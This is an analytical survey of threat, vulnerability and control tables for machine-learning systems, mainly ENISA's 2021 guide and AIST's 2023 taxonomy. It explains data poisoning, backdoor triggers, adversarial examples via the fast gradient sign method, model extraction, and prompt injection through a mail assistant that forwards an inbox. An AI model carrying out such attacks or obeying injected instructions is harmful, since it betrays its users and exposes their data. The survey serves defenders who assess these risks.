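# Threat, Vulnerability and Control Tables for Machine-Learning Systems

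## What the tables contain and the terms they use

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a junk mail filter, for instance, an engineer collects messages that people have already sorted and uses an algorithm to derive a rule from them. The learned rule is called the model. Software made this way has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, and since about 2020 cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and research institutes have published tables about them. A full table has columns for the attack, the weakness that lets it succeed, and a measure against it.

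One such row comes from *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a guide by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The attack is poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from. The weakness is that nobody checks the training data for poisoned samples, and the measure is to remove suspicious ones. For example, a mail provider's spam filter might learn from users' reports. A spammer opens a few hundred accounts and reports the spam as wanted mail. If the provider trains on every report, the next version of the filter lets the spam through. A provider that follows the row looks for reports that are inconsistent with the rest and drops them before training. The row does not include a method for finding suspicious samples (ENISA puts example methods in a separate annex) or any figure for how often removing them works.

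### Asset, threat, vulnerability, control, risk

The terms come from the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information-security standards, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), a taxonomy from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), restates them for machine learning. An asset is anything of value that needs protection. Here the assets are the users' reports, the training data, the trained filter and the mail service around it. A threat is a potential cause of harm to an asset. A vulnerability is a weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit. It does no damage by itself, so an unchecked training set works well until someone poisons it. A control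 is a measure against the risk that a threat will exploit a vulnerability.

Risk connects the other terms. ISO/IEC (2022) defined it in standard 27005 as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broad enough to include good outcomes. For information security, a note to the definition narrows it to the potential that threats exploit the vulnerabilities of an asset and so harm an organisation. A control can intervene at any point in this sequence. For example, the mail provider can check the samples, accept reports only from long-standing accounts, or keep last week's filter ready to restore.

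The size of a risk depends on how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and the basic three-column row records neither. The row on poisoning is the same for a provider with a million customers and a firm that filters fifty inboxes of its own, though the provider faces a far greater risk. Kawamoto and colleagues say that they offer no method of risk assessment. They expect a team to rank its threats and vulnerabilities and work down the list, since it will probably not manage to implement every control. A table is therefore an input to a risk assessment, and checking off every row does not complete the assessment.

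Anyone comparing catalogues can no longer look up most of the shared vocabulary in ISO/IEC 27000. It used to be the dictionary for its family of standards, but ISO/IEC (2026) stated in the foreword to the sixth edition, published in July 2026, that it is "no longer a terminology document". The consultancy IsecT counted 65 definitions removed and 12 left (*Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, 2026). The change has little effect here because ISO/IEC 27005 has its own entries for risk, threat and vulnerability.

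The word "threat" also varies in meaning. Under the definition, a flood or a careless employee is a threat, but in most of the machine-learning tables the word means a type of deliberate attack. ENISA's 2021 list is one exception, as it also includes human error and failure to report an incident. Two catalogues may therefore differ in their number of threats only because they count different things.

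### The life cycle of a machine-learning system

Most of the catalogues tie their entries to stages in building and running a system. The team behind the spam filter first collects data and cleans it by removing duplicates and broken records. It then turns each message into numbers, because a model computes on numbers. Next it chooses a kind of model and trains the model on the data.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of attacks on machine learning, treat a model as a function h(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, the training algorithm looks for the θ that makes the average error small:

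(1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The team uses a second set of examples, the validation data, to tune settings that training does not adjust, and a third set, the test data, to measure the finished model. It then deploys and monitors the filter, retraining it from time to time because spam changes. Many teams skip part of this process by further training someone else's model on their own data, a practice called transfer learning.

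The catalogues divide the path into different numbers of stages. ENISA's 2021 table has ten, from data collection to monitoring, while Kawamoto and colleagues use five phases of development followed by operation. An attack and its damage often fall in different stages, which matters more than how many stages a table has. The spammer poisons the reports during data collection, and the harm occurs weeks later, when the filter is in use, so a team that guards only the running system does not prevent the poisoning.

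Papernot and colleagues explain why ordinary testing does not close the gap. A test score predicts later performance only if the inputs the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the training and test data. Most attacks break that assumption, either in training or in use. The score is also an average, so a filter can score very well and still fail on the rare kinds of message that attackers look for.

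### The attack families

In evasion, the attacker changes the input but not the model, replacing x with a slightly different x + δ for which the output is wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a spammer might swap a few words in a message until the filter passes it. ENISA gives the example of an image projected on a house that makes a self-driving car brake suddenly.

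Poisoning changes θ by altering the training data or the model directly. ENISA gives the example of someone repeatedly telling an image recogniser that dogs are cats. A backdoor is a more careful form of poisoning. The poisoned filter treats mail normally unless a message contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters in the subject line, in which case it always lets the message through. The filter passes its tests because the test messages will not contain the trigger.

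Model extraction means querying a model to work out its properties or to train a copy of it. The attacker only needs to be able to send inputs and read the outputs. A competitor might use the copy in its own product, and a spammer might use it to practise evasion in private.

Membership inference uses the same channel to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Models often give more confident answers on examples they were trained on, and that difference can reveal that the record was included. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

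A sponge example is an input built to make a model use excessive time or energy. One such message takes a mail filter far longer than usual to process, and a large number of them can delay everyone's mail.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single run of text. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's mail may open a message containing the sentence "forward this inbox to the following address" and forward the inbox.

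Security engineers sort harm into loss of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (the system gives wrong results) and availability (the system stops serving its users). Papernot and colleagues applied this scheme to machine learning in 2016. Extraction and membership inference target confidentiality. Evasion and most poisoning attacks target integrity, sponge examples target availability, and prompt injection can target any of the three, depending on what the model can access.

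The catalogues differ more in the names they use than in the attacks they cover. ENISA groups extraction and membership inference as "oracle" attacks. ISO/IEC 27090, the newest of the catalogues, lists extraction as model stealing, according to IsecT's summary of the standard, *ISO/IEC 27090*. The summary also lists prompt injection, which is not in ENISA's 2021 table.

### Why general catalogues fell short

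Organisations already had long lists of controls when these attacks became known. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 describes the controls. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, the control catalogue for federal systems. These lists are broad. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, for example, covers access control, staff screening and cabling security (ISO/IEC, 2022). It has 93 controls, down from 114, according to *What’s new about ISO/IEC 27002:2022?*, a note from BSI, Britain's standards body. Eleven are new, on subjects such as cloud services and data leakage, but none of these deals specifically with attacks on trained models.

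ENISA reviewed the ISO and NIST lists for its guide and concluded that conventional controls work well for information systems but that machine learning needs additional ones. Kawamoto and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a wider set of security standards, including those for industrial control systems.

Access control keeps out unauthorized users, but evasion and extraction attacks can come from a paying customer who sends inputs through the service's normal interface. Poisoned data can come from a public source that nobody broke into. Patching, the usual answer to a software flaw, has no full equivalent for machine-learning models. Kawamoto and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no known learning algorithm produces models that behave correctly on all adversarial examples, so a team has to limit the damage by other means, such as restricting who can send inputs to the model.

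That last measure is an ordinary access control, so the older lists are still useful. ENISA deliberately included conventional controls in its table, reasoning that measures specific to machine learning would be incomplete on their own. NIST has gone further and is building directly on an older list, SP 800-53. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that NIST plans to adapt the list to AI through overlays, each of which selects and adjusts existing controls for one kind of system. This is practical because federal agencies already use SP 800-53, and security officers who know it do not have to learn a second scheme.

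ENISA wrote its guide mainly to help project teams find the threats that apply to them. It also named regulators and data-protection authorities, who can use the guide in their own risk analysis, and standardisation bodies, who can use it to see what a future standard should cover. ENISA did not list auditors as readers, but they become involved when an organisation seeks certification of its security management against ISO/IEC 27001. Under the procedure in ISO/IEC 27005, a team chooses its controls, compares them with the annex of ISO/IEC 27001 and draws up a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it has adopted and why. An auditor can check the team's practice against that statement. The annex has no control written for backdoors or membership inference, so a team that wants such a control in its statement must find it elsewhere, and the machine-learning tables are an obvious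 source.

### From a threat list to six catalogues

ENISA had published an earlier list of threats in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (December 2020), which it prepared with a working group that included people from Airbus, Mastercard and Germany's federal security office. The report lists 74 threats in eight categories, including deliberate abuse, unintentional damage, outages, disasters and legal action. Some threats appear more than once because they can be either accidental or deliberate. For each threat, the report gives the assets and security properties it could affect and the relevant stage of the life cycle. The assets fall into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and environments, and artefacts. The life cycle has twelve phases, starting with the definition of a business goal.

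ENISA's 2020 document has no columns for vulnerabilities or controls. ENISA's method had five steps: set the security objectives, survey the system, identify the assets, identify the threats, and identify the vulnerabilities. It left the last step largely for later work, arguing that vulnerabilities depend on how a system is used, and called for a "toolbox" of measures against the threats. A year later, ENISA added both columns and reduced the 74 threats to six, with seven sub-threats.

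Other bodies built their tables differently. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began with attackers' techniques, and its catalogue ATLAS, which Microsoft helped to create, follows the stages of actual attacks. OWASP, a volunteer foundation for software security, asks its contributors which risks matter most. ISO and IEC work through committees of national experts, who started on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. The standard was published on October 14, 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), its entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. NIST is still preparing its overlays. It renamed the project in October 2026, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

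| Catalogue | Publisher | Date | Starting point | Threats | Vulnerabilities | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Machine Learning Algorithms | ENISA | 2021 | Published literature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Security Taxonomy | AIST | 2023 | Assets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ATLAS | MITRE | 2020, updated since | Observed techniques | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control overlays | NIST | In draft since 2025 | Existing controls | Yes | No | Yes |
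| Top 10 lists and AI Exchange | OWASP | From 2023 | Expert consensus | Yes | Mixed with threats | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | 2026 | Expert consensus | Yes | In the text only | Yes |

Only ENISA and AIST give vulnerabilities their own column, which helps readers see when a change to a system has reduced a weakness. Suppose the mail provider stops using customers' reports and trains only on messages that its own staff have sorted. A table that maps threats directly to controls would look the same as before, with poisoning still listed as a threat and data cleaning as a control. ENISA's table also lists "use of uncontrolled data" among the weaknesses behind poisoning, so the provider can see that this weakness has mostly gone away.

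## ENISA's table of 2021: from published attacks to controls

ENISA drew its table mostly from published documents. It collected and analysed more than 200 on machine learning, about a hundred of them on security, and took attacks, weaknesses and countermeasures from them. The bibliography has 232 entries, at least three of which are repeats. Most are research papers, but others include blog posts, reports from Germany's federal security office and a news story about graffiti that fools road-sign recognition software.

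ENISA's expert working group on AI advised on each stage of the work. ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement that accompanied the guide, lists members from several EU bodies, including Europol and the European Defence Agency, and from the telecommunications standards institute ETSI, universities and industry. The guide calls its reading a systematic review but does not give the search terms, the rules for choosing documents or the changes the experts requested, so another team could not repeat the exercise to check whether it produced the same rows.

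The work had three stages. ENISA classified learning algorithms, then listed threats and the vulnerabilities behind them, and finally looked for controls.

### The algorithms

ENISA chose 40 of the most commonly used learning algorithms and classified each by field of use (vision, language and speech, or "classic data science"), type of input data and how it learns. In supervised learning, the training examples come with correct answers, such as messages already marked as spam or not spam. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in examples without answers, such as groups of similar customers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards.

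The list also records whether a person can understand an algorithm's decisions and whether the algorithm gives a probability with each answer. The probability is useful to an attacker. If a spammer can see that changing one word lowers the filter's estimated probability of spam from 99% to 80%, they know that the change helped and can build on it.

The full list, in an annex, has 42 rows instead of 40, and several are odd. Three of them (Adam, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent) are procedures for setting a model's parameters, not kinds of model. MobileNet, a compact network for recognising images, appears under clustering, while the similar EfficientNet appears under classification. ENISA lists GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, as a supervised text classifier, but in the same row defines it as producing human-like text. The classifier label leaves out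 what matters for security, which is that people give such a model instructions and act on what it writes. The label is defensible in the narrow sense that a language model chooses each next fragment of text from a fixed list.

ENISA wanted this taxonomy to link threats logically to controls, but the finished tables hardly use it. They tie threats and controls to stages of the life cycle, and only one sub-threat, the modification of labels, is marked as specific to supervised learning. ENISA concluded that the controls can apply to all algorithms, though the methods for implementing them may suit only some. A bank that uses a decision tree to approve loans therefore cannot look up the rows for decision trees. However, the bibliography marks most papers by type of data and type of learning, so the bank can follow the reference numbers for a threat to find papers on data like its own.

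### The threats

For the second stage, ENISA started with its 2020 threat list, added attacks from the security papers and consulted the experts. This produced six threats and seven sub-threats, each marked against ten lifecycle stages: data collection, data cleaning, preprocessing, model design, training, testing, optimisation, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. The last two columns below give the number of vulnerabilities and references that ENISA lists for each main threat, excluding those for the sub-threats.

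| Threat | Sub-threats | Stages marked for the main threat | Vulnerabilities | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial examples made with inside knowledge of the model | Monitoring | 6 | 53 |
| Oracle attacks | None | Monitoring | 7 | 11 |
| Poisoning | Label modification | All except testing and evaluation | 11 | 27 |
| Model or data disclosure | Data disclosure; model disclosure | All | 5 | 4 |
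| Compromise of components | None | All | 13 | 4 |
| Failure or malfunction | Human error; denial of service; unreported incident | Deployment and monitoring | 10 | 5 |

ENISA has no separate stage for ordinary use, so attacks on a running model fall under monitoring. A sub-threat can be marked for different stages than its parent. For example, failure occurs only at deployment and monitoring, but the human error behind it can occur at any stage.

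Oracle attacks extract secrets by querying the model. Disclosure covers leaks by other routes, such as poor access control, a colleague's mistake or a supplier that receives the training data. ENISA conceded that oracle attacks could count as a kind of disclosure but listed them separately to cover each fairly. Compromise means tampering with a component or a development tool, such as an open-source library. Failure includes an unreliable hosting service but not a model that is merely too inaccurate for its job.

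The sub-threat under evasion depends on how much the attacker knows. ENISA's example is the fast gradient sign method, which computes an adversarial example x′ from an ordinary input x with the correct answer y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(h(x; θ), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives, for each number in the input, whether raising it would increase or decrease the model's error. The method moves every number by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. In an image, the change to each pixel can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker needs the parameters θ to compute the gradient directly, so ENISA names "too much information available on the model" as a vulnerability here. An attacker without θ can still train a substitute model on similar data, make adversarial examples for the substitute and use them against the real model, as ENISA describes in a footnote.

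### The controls

In the third stage ENISA started from the vulnerabilities and looked for measures against them, both in the research papers and in ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and NIST's SP 800-53. The experts reviewed the result. The 37 controls fall into three groups:

- 11 organisational controls, such as limiting access by role, documenting projects and keeping an inventory of assets
- 10 technical controls, such as analysing risks, checking software components for known flaws and protecting test environments
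- 16 controls specific to machine learning, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data and withholding probabilities from users

More than half of the list is therefore conventional security. Most of the definitions of organisational controls begin with "As all applications". The groups are loosely defined. ENISA classes removing suspicious samples from the training data as a technical control, though only learning systems have training data, and it classes staff awareness training as specific to machine learning.

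ENISA marked which of the same ten stages each control applies to, but 22 of the 37 controls, including all 11 organisational ones, apply at every stage. The stage columns therefore rule out few controls for a team that wants to know what to do during, say, data cleaning.

Annex C gives examples of how to put the controls into practice. Twelve controls have techniques from the research literature, 21 have points from the ISO and NIST catalogues, and four have no examples. For two of these four, federated learning (training on several servers so that the data need not leave them) and using models to which adversarial examples transfer less easily, ENISA gives only reference numbers. The cells for the other two, assessing a model's exposure and making it resilient to its environment, are empty.

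The examples that do appear vary in quality. ENISA gives the same four points, on business continuity, disaster recovery, backups and public relations, for including machine learning in incident detection and response as for including it in the organisation's resilience strategy. All four help after an attack, but none helps a team detect one.

### Poisoning, from threat to technique

Annex B maps threats to vulnerabilities and controls. Its entry for poisoning has 11 vulnerabilities and 13 links to controls, plus one vulnerability and one link for label modification. The table below follows each link to the example method in Annex C.

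| Vulnerability | Control | Group | Example method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model easy to poison | Choose a more resilient model design | Specific | Bagging, weighted bagging, TRIM |
| Model easy to poison | Maintain the security of components over time | Specific | Regular audits with an action plan |
| Model easy to poison | Assess the model's exposure | Technical | None |
| Too little data to withstand poisoning | Enlarge the training set | Specific | Data augmentation |
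| Poor management of access rights | Limit access by role to what each person needs | Organisational | Least privilege, separation of duties |
| Poor data management | Meet data security requirements | Organisational | Data classification, leak detection, protection in transit |
| No defined indicators of proper functioning | Define and monitor indicators | Technical | Dashboard, change management, code integrity checks |
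| Attacks not considered | Train staff in awareness of attacks | Specific | Training sessions, local risk reporting |
| Uncontrolled data | Control all data that the model uses | Technical | Data sanitisation, RONI, tRONI, human review |
| Unsafe data or models, for instance in transfer learning | Use reliable sources | Technical | Inventory of connections to external systems |
| No check for poisoning | Check the model for poisoning after evaluation | Specific | STRIP |
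| Poisoned samples not detected | Clean the training set | Technical | Data sanitisation, RONI, tRONI, human review |
| Weak access protection for components | Follow identity and access policies | Organisational | Multi-factor authentication, remote access policy |
| Label modification: unreliable source of labels | Use reliable sources | Technical | Inventory of connections to external systems |

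Several of these names mean little to anyone outside the field, and ENISA does not explain most of them. The example from the first section, in which a spammer uses a few hundred accounts to report spam to a mail provider as wanted mail, shows what they involve.

Bagging trains many filters and combines their votes. Each filter is trained on its own random sample of the training messages, usually as large as the full set of n messages but drawn with replacement, so some messages appear more than once and others not at all. A given poisoned message is missing from each sample with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n, so on average more than a third of the filters are trained without it. Bagging works better against a handful of poisoned messages than against hundreds, because with hundreds almost every sample contains some. Weighted bagging is meant to reduce this problem by drawing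 unusual-looking examples less often.

TRIM trains on the examples that fit best. The team guesses how many of its n examples might be poisoned, say p, and looks for the parameters θ and the set I of n − p examples that together give the smallest average error:

(1/(n − p)) Σ loss(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in I

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM fits a model to a random set, keeps the n − p examples with the smallest errors, fits again and repeats until the error stops falling. Jagielski and colleagues devised TRIM for regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a house price. A spam filter sorts messages into classes, so the mail provider would have to adapt the method, a step that ENISA's row leaves out.

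RONI stands for "reject on negative impact". The team keeps a small set of messages that it trusts and trains the filter twice, once on its current data D and once on D plus a candidate message z. It then measures both versions on the trusted messages:

impact(z) = accuracy(D + z) − accuracy(D)

If the impact is clearly negative, the team rejects z. The variant tRONI measures the effect on a particular target rather than on overall accuracy, which helps when a poisoned message does harm in only one place. Both methods take a lot of computation because each candidate requires separate training. A spammer may also get past RONI by sending many reports that each do very little damage.

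Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples, such as flipped or cropped images, to dilute poisoned data. ENISA notes that a larger training set helps more against attacks that lower a model's overall performance than against backdoors. Judging by their titles, one of the two papers it cites for the technique is about malware detection and the other is about adversarial risk, so neither is about poisoning.

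STRIP looks for backdoors by blending an input with many clean inputs and recording the model's prediction for each blend. The predictions for an ordinary input vary because the blending destroys much of its content. If the input carries a trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's chosen class. STRIP measures this variation as entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's probability for class i, and flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

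ENISA recommends using STRIP to check the model itself, before release and then regularly. However, STRIP can only flag an input that contains the trigger, and the provider's test messages don't contain it. STRIP is more useful on incoming mail once the filter is running, but every message then needs many extra predictions, and ENISA warns in a footnote that the overhead may be huge.

The last row best fits the spammer's attack, because the spammer's accounts are an unreliable source of labels and the control is to use reliable sources. ENISA sensibly advises teams to ask whether they trust the contributors enough. But its example method, keeping an inventory of connections to external systems and reviewing it regularly, does not help the provider decide which customers' reports to believe. Of the 13 controls in the main entry, five come with a technique from research, seven with general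 security practice and one with neither.

### What the reference counts measure

ENISA cites 53 references for evasion, about half of the 104 it gives for its six main threats. Two of the 53 are the same paper, so they cover 52 different works. The total also counts some works more than once. For example, ENISA cites *Misleading learners* (Nelson et al., 2009), a paper on spam filters, for both evasion and poisoning.

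The counts reflect what researchers study. Researchers can study evasion with only a public dataset and a downloadable model, but to study leaked models they would need companies to admit to the leaks. ENISA saw the same effect within its own list, writing that classification has many more examples of vulnerabilities because it is so popular, and that research on supervised learning supplies more example methods. A hospital that divided its security budget in proportion to these counts would spend thirteen times as much on evasion as on the disclosure of models and patient data, without any evidence that evasion is more likely.

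The shorter lists of references also provide less support than their length suggests. ENISA cites its own 2020 report for all six threats, and that report is one of only four references each for disclosure and compromise. The other three references for disclosure are a French text on data-protection technology and two papers on privacy-preserving algorithms. All three titles describe defences without mentioning a leak.

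The number of vulnerabilities listed for a threat does not track the number of papers cited. Compromise of components has 13 vulnerabilities and only four references, while evasion has six vulnerabilities and 53 references. Most of the 13 are familiar from ordinary IT security, such as poor management of access rights, vulnerable software components and a supplier with low security. ENISA could find these through general standards and its experts, without papers on machine learning. The table therefore draws on research for evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks and relies largely on established security practice for the rest. This method works for attacks that researchers have already described and for weaknesses that machine learning shares with other software, but it cannot find attacks that are specific to machine learning and not yet described.

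### Gaps and caveats

Prompt injection was such a case. The name came into use only in 2022, and ENISA's table has no row for it. The closest entry is evasion, which ENISA defines as finding small changes to an input that cause large changes in the output. But an attacker can make a mail assistant forward an inbox with a plain-language instruction, which does not have to be small. None of the 37 controls fits well either. ENISA's role-based access control limits what people can do to the model and its data, but the assistant's owner needs to limit what the model can do to other systems.

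ENISA deliberately left out threats to the supporting infrastructure. If someone breaks into the cloud server that runs the spam filter, the owner has to turn to the general standards. Leaving these threats to the general standards is reasonable, provided that readers notice the omission.

The report also contains plain mistakes. In the entry for evasion, one control cell lists a vulnerability, the lack of a process for keeping components secure. ENISA probably meant the control that establishes such a process. The shorter list of vulnerabilities in the main text repeats one evasion item and omits another that appears in the annex. In the bibliography, an apparent search-and-replace has turned "connectionist", a word for neural networks, into "ConnectioNIST 800-53". These mistakes do little harm by themselves, but a team that copies the table into its own risk register should check each row.

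More seriously, ENISA acknowledged that its controls "are not validated in depth" and that there is no standard way to implement them. It warned that attackers who adapt to a defence may get around it, and called for common benchmarks so that teams can compare methods. A reference beside a control shows only that a paper discusses the method. For example, the 11 references for resilient model design include a paper by Carlini and Wagner on how they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

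Many of the definitions include warnings. Hiding a model's probabilities makes adversarial examples harder to build, but ENISA notes that an attacker can sometimes compensate by sending more queries. Changing inputs before they reach the model can disrupt an attack, but it can also worsen results for honest users. A model whose decisions are easy to understand may be easier to fool.

The clearest trade-off concerns differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

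Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so membership inference reveals very little. If ε is 5, including the record can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee. A smaller ε requires more random noise in training, which makes the model less accurate, and ENISA warns that the loss of performance can be large. It asks for models that respect differential privacy "to a sufficient degree" but suggests no value for ε, so a hospital could choose almost any value and claim to have met the requirement.

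ENISA advises teams to settle these trade-offs case by case, by assessing the risks of their own application and choosing measures in proportion to the threat. This advice is sound, but it leaves the hardest part, making those judgements, to the reader.

### After 2021

ENISA does not appear to have revised the table. Its web page for the guide is still dated December 14, 2021, and lists no later edition or replacement.

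Polemi and Praça (2023) wrote in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, a report for ENISA, that the agency's 2020 and 2021 studies do not fully cover the life cycle, the infrastructure or the supply chain. Their framework builds on those studies and has three layers. The first covers the security of the infrastructure that hosts an AI system, which the 2021 guide had excluded. The second adds practices specific to AI, and the third adds practices for particular sectors such as health and energy. Polemi and Praça also surveyed the national authorities that would have to monitor and enforce security requirements for AI, and found that their readiness was low.

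ENISA had said in 2021 that the next step should be to study specific uses. It published two such studies alongside the framework, according to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*. One deals with medical imaging and the other with forecasting demand on electricity grids.

ENISA's most recent work in this area, published in July 2026, covers a different subject, cybersecurity in what it calls the frontier AI era (ENISA, 2026). It recommends how governments, defenders and service providers can face "machine-speed threats". ENISA describes the recommendations as an initial set, not a complete checklist, and does not present them as an update of the 2021 table.

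CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, may do more about the lack of validation. It covers poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, and is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. The draft went to national bodies for comment, a stage called enquiry, in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 12, 2027.

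## The AIST taxonomy: from assets to vulnerabilities and controls

The taxonomy by Kawamoto and colleagues, published in January 2023, has 38 vulnerabilities and 49 controls. They started from the things an organisation needs to protect, then worked out who could tamper with each and where a defence could go, whereas ENISA started from already published attacks. The main benefit of starting from assets is that it shows where a control ought to exist even if nobody has developed a good one.

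### Assets, suppliers and attackers

The taxonomy lists 12 assets, from the source of the training data to the system's output. For each asset, the table below gives an example from the mail provider's spam filter and the parties that might supply it.

| Asset | Example | Possible suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Data source | Customers who report mail | A source manager, or nobody |
| A2 Dataset | Their reports, cleaned and labelled | A data provider or the developer |
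| A3 Pre-trained model | A public language model that the team adapts | A model provider, or nobody |
| A4 Learning mechanism | The training program and its settings | A software provider or the developer |
| A5 Trained model | The filter | The developer |
| A6 System | The mail service around the filter | The developer and the operator |
| A7 Data source in operation | People who send mail | A source manager, or nobody |
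| A8 Data in operation | Incoming messages | A data provider, an end-user or the operator |
| A9 Computing environment and organisation | The provider's servers and staff | The operator |
| A10 Output | Verdicts of spam or not spam | Nobody |
| A11 Data source for retraining | Customers who report mail after launch | A source manager, or nobody |
| A12 Dataset for retraining | The later reports | A data provider, the developer, or nobody |

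"Nobody" can mean that no one controls a source, such as the roadside scenes a self-driving car films, or that a project does not use the asset. The system (A6) has seven parts: programs for access control, pre-processing, running the model, post-processing and monitoring, plus other software and the system's specification.

There are also 12 stakeholders: three kinds of data-source manager, three kinds of data provider, the providers of pre-trained models and of training software, the developer, the operator, the end-user, and the "model user", an outside party that builds on a model the developer supplies. Four assets have one possible supply arrangement, six have two, and two have three. That makes 1⁴ × 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations, which Kawamoto and colleagues give as around 500.

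A team only has to examine the arrangements that apply to its own assets. These identify the possible attackers, because whoever supplies an asset can tamper with it. For a hospital's dataset, the possible attacker is the broker if the hospital buys the data, or its own developers if it builds the dataset itself. Outsiders are also possible attackers, though they may first need to exploit an ordinary software flaw. The mail provider collects reports from people it does not control, so anyone who opens an account is a possible attacker.

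### Threats in development, operation and model provision

The threats fall into three groups by when they occur. T1 covers development, where an attacker can poison the data (T1.1) or tamper directly with a pre-trained model, the training software or the finished model (T1.2). T2 covers five attacks during operation: exploiting a poisoned model, model extraction, evasion, sponge attacks, and leakage of training data, including membership inference.

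T3 concerns models that one organisation passes to another. If a hospital shares a diagnostic model with a company, the company has the model's parameters and can study them to recover information about patients in the training data. Limiting the number of queries, a common defence for online services, does not prevent this, because the company can run the model on its own computers. The supplier of a model may also have poisoned it, but Kawamoto and colleagues file that case under T1.2.

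The AIST taxonomy lists poisoning and the exploitation of a poisoned model separately because a planted backdoor does no harm until someone sends an input with the trigger. The defender can therefore try to stop the attack at either stage, by cleaning the data or the model, or by cleaning the inputs. Februus does the latter by removing possible triggers from inputs while the system is running.

The taxonomy also includes purposes of poisoning that, according to Kawamoto and colleagues, no earlier taxonomy had covered. An attacker can poison a model so that it wastes computing resources or leaks secrets. A large model can hold more information than its task requires, so a dishonest developer could hide patient records in the parameters of a hospital's model and read them out once the model is in use.

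### Data poisoning, one asset at a time

An attacker often attacks only one asset, but a defence can go in several places. Kawamoto and colleagues find these places by tracing the flow of data backwards. If the filter lets spam through, the fault lies in the trained model (A5), which came from the training program (A4), which used the dataset (A2), which came from customers (A1). The spammer tampered only with the reports, but a better training program might have limited the damage. The table for data poisoning therefore covers all four assets and the two for retraining. It lists nine vulnerabilities, each with one control.

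The numbers show how the entries fit together. V2.3 is the third vulnerability of asset 2, and C2.3 is the control for it. These are the four entries for the dataset, with the examples that Kawamoto and colleagues give in their text:

| Vulnerability | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| V2.1 No process to evaluate whether datasets are trustworthy | C2.1 Evaluate them | Digital signatures, the supplier's reputation, how the supplier collected the data |
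| V2.2 No controls to prevent or mitigate poisoning | C2.2 Apply such controls | Securing development software and its environment |
| V2.3 No process to detect poisoning | C2.3 Use detection techniques | Removing outliers, checking content |
| V2.4 No process to make datasets resilient | C2.4a Synthesise or pre-process data | Data augmentation, more training examples |

C2.1 is of little use to the mail provider, which compiles the dataset itself and has no supplier to vet. The relevant control is C1.1, which checks whether the source of the data, here the customers, is trustworthy. C2.2 protects the computers that store the reports, but the spammer doesn't need to break into them. Removing outliers (C2.3) works well against a small number of poisoned examples, but a few hundred similar reports may look less like outliers and more like reports from a normal group of customers. Adding more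 genuine reports (C2.4a) dilutes the false ones without making the filter less accurate.

None of these measures is certain to work, and Kawamoto and colleagues concede that developers who collect data directly from the outside world may be unable to exclude poisoned examples. They therefore recommend several layers of defence. After protecting the dataset, the provider can protect the training program, where bagging may help (C4.1), and then the trained model (C5.3). For example, removing some of the trained network's nodes and retraining it on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the model may perform worse if there is too little clean data.

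For attacks on a running model, vulnerabilities and controls no longer pair one to one. V6.3b, a component that leaks information about its model, has four controls. They change the dataset (C2.4b), change the training method (C4.5b), measure the risk (C5.4b) and improve the finished model (C5.5b). The final letter of each code stands for the threat: b for extraction, c for evasion, d for sponge attacks and e for leakage of training data. Controls for different threats can conflict. For example, some techniques that make a model more robust to adversarial examples (C5.5c) also make it leak more about its training data, which C5.5e is meant to prevent.

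A team that copies the table on data poisoning should correct its caption, which numbers the threat T2.1 instead of T1.1.

### Controls that research had neglected

Kawamoto and colleagues put a mark on controls that they thought researchers had not studied enough. Eleven entries have it:

- Exploiting a poisoned model: restricting what the component reveals (C6.4)
- Model extraction: changing the dataset, the training method or the finished model (C2.4b, C4.5b and C5.5b)
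- Sponge attacks: all six controls in the table
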